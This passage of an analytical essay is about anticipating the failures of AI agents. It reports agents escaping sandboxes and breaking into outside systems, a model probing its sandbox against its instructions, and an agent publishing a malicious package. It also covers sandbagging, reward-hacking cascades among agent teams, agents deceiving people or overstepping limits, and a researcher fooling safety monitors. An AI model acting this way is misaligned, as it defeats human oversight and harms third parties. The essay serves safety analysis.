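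Supporters answer that powerful AI systems will search for any gap, so only a proof can cover every route open to a given class of attacker. This argument is good where the class and the routes are known. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the world model to overestimate danger wherever it is uncertain. This would have saved the dentist's records, because the model would have counted a backup only after someone had restored a file from it. But an agent that must treat a folder as the last copy whenever it is unsure will free very little disk space.

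The objections are weaker when the proof is about a computer system that people have built and can describe exactly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving properties of the infrastructure around an agent, such as which files a process can read or write. ARIA, a British research funding agency that had backed a programme led by Dalrymple, has also moved towards more practical uses. The programme dropped its plan for a dedicated machine-learning team, partly because ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected (ARIA, 2025). It now aims to build tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*), and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. If agents make proofs easy to produce, the hard part will be deciding what to prove and checking that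 the description matches the system.

### How the boundary can fail

*Containment Verification* (2026) describes how to prove that an agent stays within its limits without assuming anything about the model's intentions. The proof holds only if everything the agent can do to the outside world passes through the boundary the developers verified. Ordinary limits depend on the same condition, and in 2026 that condition failed in two different ways.

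At OpenAI, the weak point was the shared service for installing software, which had an internet connection. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls the setup bad design because every agent could reach a component with network access. He points out that browser makers assume somebody will eventually break their sandbox, so they add further barriers and monitoring.

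His criticism is fair, even though the agents used previously unknown flaws. A service stocked with packages in advance and cut off from the internet would have closed that route, whatever flaws it had. But someone would have had to choose those packages, and agents often discover what they need only partway through a task.

Anthropic's test environment was supposed to be offline but wasn't. No proof about the sandbox's software would have revealed this, because the mistake was in how people had connected it. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before each batch of tests would probably have revealed the mistake. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that experts suggest fully cordoned-off environments for models with the strongest hacking skills. That would address OpenAI's problem, but a team that wrongly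 believes its environment is cordoned off would still have Anthropic's problem.

A limit can also be updated in one place while the agent still acts on the old one. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the figure in its access system. The agent checked its authority only when the negotiation began, several days earlier, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

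So developers who rely on general limits still need a list, but it is a list of ways the limits could stop working. For the invoice library, it might begin like this:

- The rental company adds up charges a day late, so the agent can exceed its cap.
- The automated tests run whatever code the agent writes, on a computer with internet access.
- A developer lends the agent her own password during an emergency and forgets to change it.
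- The nightly copying program has stopped, and nobody has tried to restore the code from a copy.

This list is shorter than a list of everything the agent might do wrong, because it covers a handful of components that the developers chose. They can also test each entry without guessing the agent's reasons. Reid and colleagues suggest that testers play the part of the model and try to break out. The list will still omit unknown flaws in the software that enforces the limits. OpenAI's new rules allow for such flaws by requiring that a break-in to one service not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks.

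### The cost in usefulness

Limits often remove the reason for using an agent. AISI would have learned less about the danger if its agents had not had internet access. It now requires a justification each time it decides to grant that access. OpenAI reports that strengthening its research environment after July delayed its work at significant cost, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August.

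For a business, the cost can be easier to calculate. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks a month, and a person finishes each task it can't complete for $20. With the strongest models, CaMeL reduces the share of tasks completed by 13.4 percentage points, which would leave 134 more tasks for people at a cost of $2,680 a month, or about $32,000 a year. That is well worth it for a company whose agent can make large payments, but probably not for one whose agent only drafts replies for staff to check.

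Reid and colleagues describe two opposite ways to use agents in open environments. A company can restrict an agent to a few tools, narrow goals and set procedures. They consider this well suited to customer service and document processing, even when the customers send agents of their own. Or the company can deploy a general-purpose agent that finds new tools and deals with strangers. Safety then depends partly on shared services that nobody fully controls, such as registries that identify agents and systems that rate their reputations. Most of these services are immature, and agents may be able to manipulate them.

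Limits on the company's own agent still help in the open setting, but they cover less of the harm. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, an attacker compromises a popular server that supplies tools to agents, and within hours the attacker's instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have no business relationship with one another. Publishers can sign their tools so that agents can check where an update came from, and the registry can withdraw a bad one. A company can refuse unsigned tools, but it cannot make all publishers sign theirs.

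A company can sometimes get some of the benefit of both approaches by dividing a job between two agents. One searches the open web but has no access to private data or money. It enters a supplier, a product and a price in a fixed form, and a second, locked-down agent places the order within a spending cap. The form can still contain a false price, but it can contain a planted command only if one of its fields accepts free text.

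## How does uncertainty about capabilities change the list?

A failure mode belongs on the list only if the agent is capable of it. Developers often don't know what their agent could do, so they can't be sure which failure modes to include. General limits help, but people choose them with a particular model in mind, and the next model may be able to get around them.

### Ability, opportunity and propensity

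An agent fails in a particular way only if it has the ability to act that way, its harness and surroundings give it the opportunity, and it has some propensity to do so, meaning that it sometimes acts that way when it has both.

Take the agent that repairs a hotel-software company's code. It could forge the engineer's approval and release a change she has never seen. Suppose the key for signing approvals is on a server with an undiscovered flaw, and the agent would go after the key in 2% of the cases where something blocks a release. The chance of a forged approval is ability × opportunity × propensity, with invented numbers:

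Current model, which cannot exploit the flaw: 0 × 1 × 0.02 = 0

New model, which succeeds half the time: 0.5 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.01

The company had no forged approvals before and now has one for every 100 blocked releases, even though it hasn't changed the server or the agent's instructions.

The zero also made the other two numbers harder to see. As long as the agent could not exploit the flaw, it could not forge an approval that would alert the company to the flaw or to the agent's willingness to use it. Failed attempts might have revealed these, but testers often don't look for them. METR, for instance, thought its tests had probably involved more attempts at cheating than the successful ones it found.

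### One new ability, many new combinations

A new ability adds more than one entry to check, because the agent can combine it with everything it could already do. Suppose an agent has 30 abilities that might contribute to a failure. A 31st adds:

- 1 new ability on its own
- 30 new pairs
- 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 new triples

That makes 466 additions, and the next ability adds 497. Most of these combinations will be harmless or impossible, but an analyst has to check them to find the ones that are not.

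A missing ability also does not reliably rule out the combinations that seem to need it. Before Mythos 5 published its malicious package during Anthropic's test, it needed an account with the public package index. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the account required an email address, which required a phone number. The model tried to get money for a number and failed. It then found a free email provider and completed the registration. An analyst who knew that the model could not pay for things might have crossed "publishes malicious software" off the list.

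### Two judgements that outlived their models

AISI had accepted open internet access for earlier models and, as models improved, "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". Later agents had the same opportunity but used it differently. Because of this mistake, the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most of its testing only around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

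OpenAI's sandbox had a similar history. The weakness was not new, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the company's July disclosure, and earlier models had met the same obstacle and given up. Those runs mostly showed the limits of the earlier models, but anyone looking at them might have concluded that the sandbox worked.

It isn't clear whether those models lacked the skill to get through or stopped trying. Persistence can matter as much as skill. An OpenAI model built for long tasks spent about an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post a proposed code change in public, although its instructions were to post results only on the company's Slack. If it had given up after ten minutes, it would have looked safely contained.

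### Why tests can miss an ability

Tests most often underestimate a model's capabilities because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In spring 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit, so three in ten is a low estimate of what it could do with a larger budget.

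A little extra training can also reveal more ability. In April 2026, METR trained four models on small sets of examples in which the models followed instructions about their own written reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, the models could then control that reasoning in an average of 8.8% of cases, up from 2.9%. That is still low, but an analyst who relied on the first figure would have underestimated the ability by a factor of three.

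A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In summer 2025, METR had AI systems read GPT-5's written reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). This method works only if the model writes down the relevant reasoning. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Researchers have not settled on one way to detect sandbagging, and in December 2025 AISI published a trial of ten methods.

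Refusals can look like inability too. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. When it did try, in the weakest sandbox, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time. A tester who counted every refusal as a failure to escape would get a much lower figure:

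(1 − 0.64) × 0.45 ≈ 16%

The lower figure is how often this version of the model escaped when asked. The higher figure better indicates what it could do if more training or a different instruction removed the refusals. Both figures come from a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

Models increasingly consider whether they are in a test. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its reasoning. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A model can consider the question without reaching the right answer or changing its behavior. If it does suspect a test, it may behave better or worse. Mythos 5 published its package partly because it had decided that the setting was staged.

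Tests also become too easy. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. AISI expects that test networks without defences will soon be so easy that they can't distinguish between the strongest models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A METR staff member had anticipated this in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, which notes that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, work that would take people weeks or months. Their scores on METR's tests had suggested that such projects were beyond them.

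Finally, testers usually examine one agent at a time, while agents in use may pool their work. Suppose each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. A tester who runs one agent 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it happen. Now let 1,200 agents run, about as many as shared OpenAI's message board in July. If they search independently, the chance that at least one finds a way out is:

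1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

Once that agent posts the method, all 1,200 have it.

Pooling can also defeat limits on a single agent. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack, which the Institute for Security and Technology summarises, covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. The sessions were short-lived, so the attackers kept notes on public text-sharing and file-transfer sites and carried on from one session to the next. AISI's agents similarly reused accounts that an earlier agent had left for them.

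### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's first Frontier Risk Report is the most thorough attempt so far to assess all three conditions at once. It covers February and March 2026 and draws on access to the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

In its progress report, METR measured agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were markedly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

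METR judged propensity mainly from documented incidents and from what the companies' training rewarded, and gave little weight to artificial demonstrations. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power.

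A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, to find out how much opportunity the companies' safeguards left such a model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, and models at the time had to write such notes to do anything that complicated.

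METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The events at OpenAI do not directly test this conclusion, because the company was not trying hard to shut down its agents' message board before July. But they make METR's finding about monitors more worrying. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a summary of a later exercise in which METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July. They found some, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems,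 but METR has not verified this.

### When models stop writing their reasoning down

METR's reassurance about monitors depended on agents having to think in writing, and nine months later that is less true. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had anticipated.

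For example, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take about six minutes, according to Ifeng. Newer models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to.

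This can happen without anyone intending it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low et al., 2026) examines which parts of OpenAI's development process contribute to it. Models that predict text better after their initial training, and models with some newer designs, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Later training by trial and error, and training on text from other models, can give them more control over what they write. These are all common ways to improve a model, so Wang and colleagues expect written reasoning to become a less useful guide as models get more intelligent. They call their measures of unwritten reasoning and control over writing imperfect stand-ins for how easily a monitor could catch a model. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models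 that predict text better can do more unwritten reasoning.

Losing readable reasoning affects the list in two ways. Agents gain the ability to plan without leaving a readable plan, and one of the main methods for finding out about their other abilities becomes weaker. METR's check for sandbagging in GPT-5, for example, relied on reading the model's reasoning.

### How long does a risk assessment last?

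A risk assessment usually leaves a margin, which is how far the assessors judge the model to be from a dangerous ability. The assessment holds until progress closes that gap, so if progress is twice as fast, the assessment holds for half as long.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence about the current pace. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Suppose an assessor leaves a margin equal to six months of progress at the old pace:

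| Estimate of the new pace | Times the old pace | How long the margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 5.5 months |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 | 4.3 months |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 3.2 months |
| Highest of the alternative analyses | 2.9 | 2.1 months |

An assessment that took eleven weeks, as METR's did, would use up most of the 3.2 months before anyone could read the results. Real abilities don't grow this evenly, and a model can go from never finishing a task to finishing it often within a single release.

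The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check the conclusion. Still, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures in April. Some well-informed people had also guessed too low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

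An assessment may even be out of date on the day it appears. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

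In an open environment, other people's abilities matter as well. A developer's judgement that only a well-equipped laboratory could mount a certain attack on its agent also goes out of date. AISI found that recent models that anyone can download perform about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

Assessors can say in advance when an assessment stops applying. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models also covered future models within a stated scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing each model when it goes on sale, because companies use their strongest models internally first. More simply, the hotel-software company could let its list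 lapse after three months, or sooner if the company changes the model, gives the agent a new tool, raises the agent's budget or lets it exchange messages with other agents.

### Arguments from inability

A safety case is an argument that a system is acceptably safe. The simplest kind argues from inability, meaning that the system cannot do the harm even if it tries and nothing stops it. Nobody then needs to know whether it would try or whether the safeguards work, because the whole product is zero if one factor is zero, as in the forged approval example.

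The argument's weakness is that it describes AI systems at a particular time. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) stated that the AI systems of the time probably couldn't carry out a sophisticated cyberattack, even without safeguards. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but twelve months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face by exploiting previously unknown flaws.

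The same paper argued that a system capable of such harm would probably have to plan it in writing. The argument then depends on the system being unable to do the harm unseen, rather than unable to do it at all. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* likewise described models' limited control over their chains of thought as reassuring. Within a month, METR showed that a little training increases that control, and by December AISI had found newer models with more of it. So the inability to do harm unseen seems to be weakening too, though more slowly than the inability to do it at all.

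An argument from inability can still work, but it needs better support than a low score. The model has to fail at the step that requires the capability in question. Mythos Preview, for instance, did not complete AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first, so AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The argument is also stronger if a much more capable model fails the same test, because poor elicitation of the weaker model then matters less. A company using a small, old model to sort invoices can often rely on this kind of evidence.

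Asking people for their impressions provides much weaker evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of AI automating its research, which relied partly on a staff survey about how useful a model was. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that such questions are hard to answer accurately.

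Some inabilities don't depend on how capable the model is. A random 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around 10¹⁹ years, so a more capable agent will not guess it either. The agent might still find a copy in somebody's notes, so the safety case can claim only that the agent cannot *guess* the key.

Once a model can do the harm, developers have to argue that it has no route to the harm, that it would not take one, or that a monitor would stop it in time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) combines these arguments. It describes sandboxes for models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when OpenAI's own staff use them, and further safeguards against misuse once the public has access.

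This is harder to establish than inability, because each part can fail, and the argument about monitors still assumes that the agent cannot fool them. AISI's sandbox test measured how well that assumption holds when the monitor sees only actions. Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models, though the rate for a newer model, code-named DERWENT, was 32%. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that required the most complicated actions. So monitoring is still useful, but a developer who relies on it should make the easy escapes impossible and retest the monitor with each new model.

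### Failures that cannot happen yet

Assessors can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a model with abilities it doesn't have. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore cannot say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended company. An analyst who read only that the model had taken over a corporate network might list dozens of attacks that an ordinary security team would stop.

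People can also easily mistake strength in one area for general strength. METR's best-known graph shows the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the workforce, although the underlying tasks are in software engineering. METR's November update included tasks that require more judgement, and the results were much less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

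Listing failures that the agent isn't capable of causing wastes time. Suppose the hotel-software company's list has 40 entries, and ten of them require the agent to mislead a suspicious expert for weeks, which it cannot do. If the safeguard for each entry takes two days to build, the company spends 20 days on failures that won't occur, and the engineer may have more steps to approve. A missing entry can do far more harm, so it makes sense to err towards a longer list, but not to treat every entry as equally urgent.

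The company could instead mark the ten entries as inactive and write beside each one the ability the agent lacks and a test for it. When a new model passes a test, the company activates that entry and builds the safeguard before switching the model on. For an AI company, hiding a large rogue deployment from an active investigation would be a good inactive entry, because METR found that agents could not do it. The company would have to repeat the test often, and with strong elicitation, because METR expected that inability to be temporary.

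## What are the strongest objections to anticipating failures?

A company that updates its list of failures with every new model may still be wasting its time if nobody could have listed the failures that matter. Some critics use the mathematics of computing to argue that such failures can't be listed in advance, while others draw on the history of industrial accidents. A third group accepts that people can list failures but thinks the lists aren't worth the effort, or even do harm.

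### No program can check every program

No program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether running it will harm people. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues prove this in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), using Alan Turing's result that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

Turing's result rests on a contradiction. If a checker could always correctly predict whether a program will stop, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

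Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm. Suppose somebody has a perfect harm-checker:

1. Take any program T that only calculates and cannot affect the outside world.
2. Write a second program that runs T and, if T ever stops, wipes the dental practice's disk.
3. Ask the harm-checker about the second program. It does harm only if T stops, so the answer also reveals whether T stops.

These steps would decide the question of stopping for every program, which Turing showed to be impossible. A perfect harm-checker therefore can't exist either.

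The same reasoning applies to lists of failures. A tester could simulate every possible program, running a few steps of each in turn, and list the ones that do harm. Every harmful program would eventually be listed. But the tester could never be sure the list was complete, because a program that has run harmlessly for a billion steps may do harm on the next.

The proof rules out a checker that accepts every program, always gives an answer and is never wrong. Engineers can get around it by giving up one of these:

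- **Every program.** They can check only a restricted kind of system, such as an agent with six permitted commands.
- **Unlimited running time.** If the harness stops the agent after ten steps, six commands allow 6¹⁰ sequences, or about 60 million, and a computer can check them all. Twenty steps allow about 4 × 10¹⁵, so this becomes impractical quickly.
- **No false alarms.** They can block whatever they cannot show to be harmless. A ban on all delete commands stops the agent from deleting the only backup, but also from clearing temporary files.

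Alfonseca and colleagues answer that restricted systems would be useless against problems such as epidemics or climate change, which require a general programming language and the state of the world as input. This judgement about usefulness may be true, but the theorem does not establish it. They also apply Rice's theorem, the general result that Spring used for software vulnerabilities, to "any non-trivial property" of a program. But Rice's theorem covers only properties of what a program computes. Other properties, such as a program's length or whether it stops within a million steps, can be checked.

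One of their own examples shows how much people can do without a general procedure. A "busy beaver" is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no program can identify all busy beavers. In 2016, nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states was the busy beaver, because about 40 others might still have stopped after writing more symbols. In 2024, an online group, many of them amateurs, settled every remaining case and confirmed that it was, with a computer-checked proof.

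The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out proving that a particular harness blocks a particular action. It also leaves out defining exactly what counts as harm, which is often harder. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that people can do this, but nobody at the dental practice had done it.

### Accidents that come from combinations

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, made a more practical objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Some systems have parts that interact in ways operators cannot easily see, and are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event quickly leads to the next. Perrow argued that several small faults in such a system will eventually combine in a way nobody planned for, faster than anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from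 how the system is built, even if they are rare. Extra safety devices may not help, since each one adds another part that can interact with the rest.

Groups of agents can easily have both properties. In Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, the small fault was a faulty test. Agents had to write code, and correct code could not pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem. The only way to pass was a kind of cheating that the instructions forbade. Some agents could also see a record of their teammates' work, with a label for whether the system had accepted it. Across 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, what they saw made an enormous difference:

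| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between rows mean little. But a developer who tested agents one at a time would have badly underestimated the problem. Suppose that 16 agents each have a 7% chance of cheating in the first round, and that the system accepts every cheat and shows it to the whole team. The chance of at least one cheat is:

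1 − 0.93¹⁶ ≈ 69%

In the next round, 94% of the agents that see an accepted cheat will cheat, and 4% of those that see only honest work:

0.69 × 0.94 + 0.31 × 0.04 ≈ 66%

The rate of the problem rose from 7% to 66% without any change to the model. How often the first step happens varies a lot, however. In another of Vaid's experiments, only two of 314 team members cheated when the record was empty.

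The safeguard contributed to the failure, a pattern Perrow would have recognised. The test was there to catch bad code, but when it accepted a cheat, it showed the other agents that cheating was allowed. Even with no teammate to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated because one sentence in the instructions said that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Catching the cheats didn't fully solve the problem. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents could still see a method that passed the test.

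A second kind of group failure involves no cheating. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so the software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each. That alone brings the average across all 100 patients to $1,080.

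A single agent usually put the patients first, but a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model, gave them less weight. The team's software caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview and 36 points with Opus 4.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes a problem is somebody else's. Each coder had one module, so the agents were less likely to test the whole system, notice the missed patients and fix the problem. Across the five models, the single agent's software caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team's. The difference fell to four points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had taken those three steps.

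In a third set of experiments, each agent worked for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such groups in 77 scenarios with a single agent that served everyone. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, agents running Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the single agent achieved 64%. With other models, most agents in the larger groups never acted. For example, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that acted fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of 16.

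Tight coupling caused visible harm when agents placed a shared food order or booked a trip. One person would make a special request, such as only a side dish. The agent that placed the order was sent this request in at least 94% of cases, but had read it before paying in only 47% to 67%, depending on the model.

Individual agents' choices sometimes look almost the same whether the group succeeds or fails. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services with limited capacity. They did worse when all nine received the same number as an input than when each received a different one, although how often they chose each service overall barely changed. Agents that share an input can all crowd into one service at once.

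### Can experiments and design answer Perrow?

Researchers found all of these effects in experiments, before a disaster revealed them. Some were also roughly predictable from earlier psychology research. Vaid expected acceptance to encourage copying because psychologists had found that people break rules more readily when they see others do so with approval. Psychologists had described diffusion of responsibility in 1968, in studies of bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

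Design changes also reduced several of the effects. In one of Vaid's experiments, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, only 2 did. In most cases, Srinivasan and colleagues brought teams close to the single agent's standard by making one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and having the manager write down the safety requirements. Paliskara and colleagues blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When they reran episodes in which Opus 5 agents had ignored a request, the agents honoured it 73% of the time with the block and 46% without it.

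But fixes that work in one setting don't reliably work in others. A lead agent improved the use of the shared computing budget, but letting only a lead pay for the shared order did no better than running the episode again. Group chat and mutual review, which many developers would try first, did not reliably close the gap in the sepsis task. At a simulated clinic, Opus 5 agents successfully handled 81% of urgent patients when they could not message one another, compared with 70% when they could. A warning was much less effective once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, and 82% of the agents cheated despite the warning.

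The size of an effect was also hard to predict. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of any model on the sepsis task, but the smallest gap, three points, when Srinivasan and colleagues asked for a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Vaid's 94% comes from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Perrow's objection is therefore weakest inside one company, which can run such experiments and loosen the coupling, for instance by hiding teammates' code until every agent has submitted its own. It remains strong on the open internet, where nobody can appoint a safety lead for agents that belong to strangers, or test the group in advance without knowing who will be in it. Perrow himself thought society should abandon a few systems, including nuclear power, because their accidents would be catastrophic,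 but keep others, such as air travel, and make them safer.

### Preparing to recover instead of predicting

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from resilience, the ability to cope with dangers once they appear. He argued that most predicted dangers never happen, so much of the money spent on preventing them is wasted, while money, knowledge and spare capacity help against dangers that nobody predicted. He also objected to forbidding anything that people have not first shown to be safe, because people learn what is safe largely by trying things and correcting their mistakes.

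Some invented numbers for the hotel-software company show the attraction. Suppose it expects its agent's failures to cost $100,000 next year, and can afford one of two plans:

- Safeguards against a list of failures that accounts for 20% of the expected cost save $20,000.
- Backups and staff on call, which halve the cost of any failure, save $50,000.

Recovery saves more here because it also works on failures outside the list. But if $90,000 of the $100,000 expected cost comes from leaks of guests' personal details, which no backup can undo, recovery saves only half of the other $10,000, or $5,000. A list that covers 20% of each kind of failure still saves $20,000. Even a poor list can therefore save more than a good recovery plan when most of the harm can't be undone.

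Wildavsky accepted that anticipation makes sense for dangers that people can predict well. Dangers that people can't predict or reverse are harder cases, and general limits are most useful for them.

Resilience also depends on foresight. The dental practice had the backup that the agent deleted only because someone had expected the main disk to fail one day. An organisation that relies on recovering from failures still has to anticipate what could disable its backups, alarms and staff. It also has to notice the failure, and two victims of Anthropic's tests had not noticed when Anthropic contacted them.

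### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly favor resilience when dealing with AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to change society profoundly but gradually, as electricity did, with many opportunities for people to intervene along the way.

They argue that the main defences belong outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, because the difference depends on what the sender does with the email. Email filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop phishing whoever wrote the message. They say the same defences would help against an AI system that acts against its users' intentions.

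"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. The paper argues that organisations generally test technology on minor tasks before relying on it for important ones, so dangerous systems will fail at minor tasks first.

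Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, advises policymakers to react quickly to effects they could not foresee instead of relying on "the false comfort of prediction". It points out that AI did not manipulate elections as many people had predicted, and that most observers were surprised when flattering chatbots harmed some users' mental health. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI in 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects.

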